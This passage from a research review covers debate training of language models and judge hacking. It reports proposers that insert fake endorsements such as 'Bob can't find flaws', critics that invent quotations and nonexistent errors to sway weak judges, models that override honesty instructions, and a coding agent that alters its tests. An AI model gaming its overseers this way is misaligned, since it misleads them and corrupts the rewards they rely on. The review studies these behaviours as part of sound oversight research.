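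The experiment used three formats. In the one-turn format, the judge read only the proposer's solution. The two-turn format added a critique, and the three-turn format also added the proposer's rebuttal. To train every turn, the program picked one at random for each problem, generated the earlier turns once, and tried several versions of the chosen turn, completing the debate from each one. The model was trained only on that turn. For an approximate upper bound on performance, the team also trained the proposer on the answer key.

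### How to tell that a judge is being fooled

Since a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let *a* be the number of right answers that the judge approves, *b* the right answers it rejects, *c* the wrong answers it approves and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

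(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. The table shows three imaginary judges, each assessing 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 66 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 81% | 0.49 |
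| fooled by the proposer | 74 | 1 | 22 | 3 | 77% | 0.24 |
| fooled by the critic | 20 | 55 | 1 | 24 | 44% | 0.24 |

For the first judge, the numerator is 66 × 15 − 9 × 10 = 900 and the denominator is about 1,849, so the coefficient is 0.49. The second judge now approves nearly every wrong answer, yet its accuracy has fallen by only four points, while its coefficient has halved. The coefficient falls just as far for the third judge, which errs in the opposite direction.

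Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. A fall alone doesn't prove that a model is exploiting the judge, because the proposer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot as it improves. In their one-turn runs, however, the share of correct answers also fell, and the solutions show how the proposer was winning approval.

### What the critic prevented

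Without a critic, the proposer learned to add approving remarks to its solutions, as though the judge or an opponent had already checked them. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

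In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile, to which the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are finished. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The proposer followed its answer of 128 with a long series of endorsements, including "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the name of the critic and no critic was taking part. The judge repeated the argument and approved it.

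When the game included a critic, these remarks did not become dominant, and the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Answer accuracy rose more slowly but then held steady, while in the one-turn runs it peaked and fell. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
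| judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| answer key | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points over training without a critic (74.7 − 72.6), and training with the answer key gained 4.7 (77.3 − 72.6). Dividing the first gain by the second gives the paper's headline figure, that debate recovered 45% of the gap. This share is sensitive to small changes because the gap is narrow. If the peak for the answer key, which comes from a single run, were one point higher or lower, debate would have recovered about 37% or 57% of the gap, respectively.

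The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher. That figure is too high, as acknowledged in its appendix, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were three runs without a critic and four with one.

Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference. The researchers found each peak by consulting the answer key, but a developer who needs debate has no key and so cannot tell when to stop training. Training past the peak does little harm under debate, whereas without a critic every further step makes the model worse.

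Part of this stability may come from smaller training updates. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, because training two players together is less stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The proposer therefore changed less at each step and may have had less chance to learn tricks. A one-turn run at the same low rate would help to separate the effect of debate from that of smaller updates. The critic seems to have done more than slow the proposer's learning, since fake endorsements had not taken over the solutions even late in training. The researchers also played debaters from different stages of training against each other, and found that both players had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the run. The stable accuracy after that point therefore looks more like a plateau than slow progress towards the same collapse.

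Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it rated higher, but the proposer learned to exploit this judge faster than the ordinary one. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic.

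### Keeping the critic short

Debate needed its own restriction, a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and answer accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, all kept the game balanced and gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

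A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one debate, the proposer derived a lower bound on a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that it could not, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. But some errors take longer to explain than the word limit allows. The researchers had to shorten the debate because one side's unanswered text was enough to mislead the judge, whereas in the complexity argument a long debate is safe because the honest side can answer everything.

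Another experiment used a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to keep its reply under 50 words. It could rarely solve a problem itself, so it relied more on the debaters. Without a critic, the proposer learned to hack this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the hacking, and a rebuttal slowed it further. Training on three-turn debates (proposal, critique and rebuttal) with the weakened judge led to nearly the same answer accuracy as training on two-turn debates with the ordinary judge.

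This is one of the few experiments in which a longer debate helped. As the theory predicts, it helped a judge that could do little alone. The transcripts are less encouraging, as the critic relied on bluffs to persuade the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold type or capitals. The proposer also used capitals in its rebuttal and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read both the critique and the rebuttal.

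### Two accounts of the same game

The results of Wells and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, although judge hacking worsens in the first study and lessens in the second.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B; the Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
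| Longest critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Last word in the longer format | critic | proposer |
| Answer accuracy without a critic | rose | peaked, then fell |
| Judge during debate | rejected more right answers | mostly stable |

Kenton and colleagues think task difficulty is the main reason. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which were also easy to judge. In their view, this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model still had to learn to solve its problems and to criticise solutions.

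The length of the critiques seems at least as important. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critic also overpowered the judge. Both teams found that a critic allowed to write at length learns to win even when it is wrong. Accuracy then collapsed in the Gemini runs but kept rising in the Qwen runs, possibly because the Gemini critic won so often that right and wrong solutions earned nearly the same reward, while in the Qwen runs their rewards still differed.

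The two papers also use different baselines. Wells and colleagues found that the judge was worse late in debate training than at the start. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge deteriorated much faster when it faced a proposer alone than it did in debate. In the Qwen runs, answer accuracy did not fall even without a critic, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent.

### How far a judge can be pushed

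According to the Gemini paper, reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether hacking depends on the gap in ability between the two or only on the quality of the judge. The experiments involved no debate. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings.

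Wang measured how much of a judge's initial resistance to wrong answers was lost during training. A judge that approves 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later has lost half its resistance, because (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The loss eventually levelled off, at a lower level for judges that had been better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69). Within each family of models, the larger judge lost less resistance, but size predicted the loss poorly across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the loss settled at 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

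It is less clear what determines how quickly hacking occurs. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge that was further ahead of the model in training was hacked sooner, by a factor of 3.5 in one of them. The gap explanation predicts the opposite, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved about as many problems as that model, so the study provides little evidence about the weak judges that debate is meant for.

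None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points on average, even though the judges approved more and more answers. One approved answer shows how a critic could help. In the problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The largest Qwen judge accepted this answer, and a critic would only have had to point out the mistake in the final addition.

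Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, skill at winning the judge's approval transferred to new problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each question needs its own mathematics. This supports Arcadia Alignment's concern that training can teach one trick that works everywhere. In a September 2026 LessWrong post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported that weaker judges and longer debates slowed improvement during training.

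### A critic that has to prove its point

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge that a critic can persuade. The method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is meant for ordinary writing and programming tasks, not for supervising superhuman systems. The critic names one specific, probable flaw in the output, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an outside checker tests the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic gets 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the writer gets 1 and the critic 0, however harsh the criticism.

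After this training, 88.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim and 72.3% for one that trained against a fixed reward model. The training needed about 77,000 checks, while checking every claim took 439,000. The gains in programming were smaller. The average score across several tests rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

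The same paper has some of the clearest evidence on whether the critic needs training. A fixed critic's proposed test cases exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first but only 33.9% later, because the programmer model had adapted to it. A critic trained alongside the programmer stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's decline, which best-of-N could not show, may explain why Arcadia Alignment gained so little from a better critic while Kenton and colleagues found a trained one essential. The effect on the final programs was small, though, with the two versions scoring 93.3% and 92.1% on HumanEval, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

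In runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, a fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims in the biographies, 82.5% against 81.7%, but it did so by causing the writer to make fewer claims. Each biography had fewer false claims and also about four fewer true ones.

*RLAC* is closer to the complexity argument than the mathematics runs are in one respect, because each dispute is reduced to a single claim that a reliable checker decides. When the checker's verdicts were replaced with random ones, the share of correct claims fell slightly below that of the untrained model. The method therefore needs a reliable way to check small claims, such as consulting Wikipedia for biographies or running the code for programs, but debate is meant to work where the best available check is someone's judgement.

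### What laboratories have stated

Google DeepMind has presented its debate training as research. In their blog post on the mathematics runs, Kenton and colleagues write that they plan to continue, especially on "fuzzy" tasks, where no program can check the result, and on the hacking that occurs in later turns. They suggest that a stronger model, kept out of the training, could replace the answer key on fuzzy tasks. They do not say in the post that any released Gemini model has gone through debate training. Anthropic's 2023 update also described experiments, which tested whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. Both fit the finding in *Comprehension Audits* that no frontier laboratory has documented such a protocol in production.

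One reason for caution is that debate took more training steps to reach its peak and made the software more complicated. Giving each debater its own copy of the model would also double the memory needed. Wells and colleagues put the price of a 100-step run at about $250, so small experiments are affordable, but a newer or larger model could easily cost ten times as much.

### Accurate answers and honest debaters

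In the mathematics runs, a solution counted as right if its final answer matched the key. A proposer could therefore succeed with faulty reasoning, and late in training it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The rule also made judging harder. A judge that finds an error in the argument can't simply reject the solution, because the answer may still be right, and checking it may require solving the whole problem. Narrowing a dispute to one step then loses much of its benefit.

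Kenton and colleagues tested dishonesty more directly by instructing the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, and one solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, and peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. The same thing happened without a critic, so the effect is not specific to debate. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending an error. A model that had learned to deceive in training, rather than being told to, might be much harder to change.

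Training also overrode instructions to be honest. The critic's standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, when it behaved the same as critics prompted to attack. With the weakened judge, a critic instructed to mislead invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The proposer's answers still improved about as much as they did against an ordinary critic.

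The researchers tried to solve this by using the answer key to reward the critic for honesty. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, so the model had the ability. A critic rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, either because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or because its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. Elasky and colleagues had found that judges benefit when the critic is better than they are at spotting errors, but here a critic could learn to spot errors and still struggle to help the judge.

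The Google DeepMind researchers accept that the critic may lie, but they admit that theirs, which used capitals and talked of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, fell short of the defence lawyer they had in mind. They see the main purpose of debate as stopping a model from being rewarded for misconduct. Their example is a coding agent that earns a high reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass, and may then learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

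The proposer and the critic were a single model with two prompts, so the model that users would receive was also rewarded for inventing quotations and claiming errors that did not exist. Its answers to mathematics problems did not get worse, but these runs measured only mathematics, so they do not show whether the bluffing spreads to other work.
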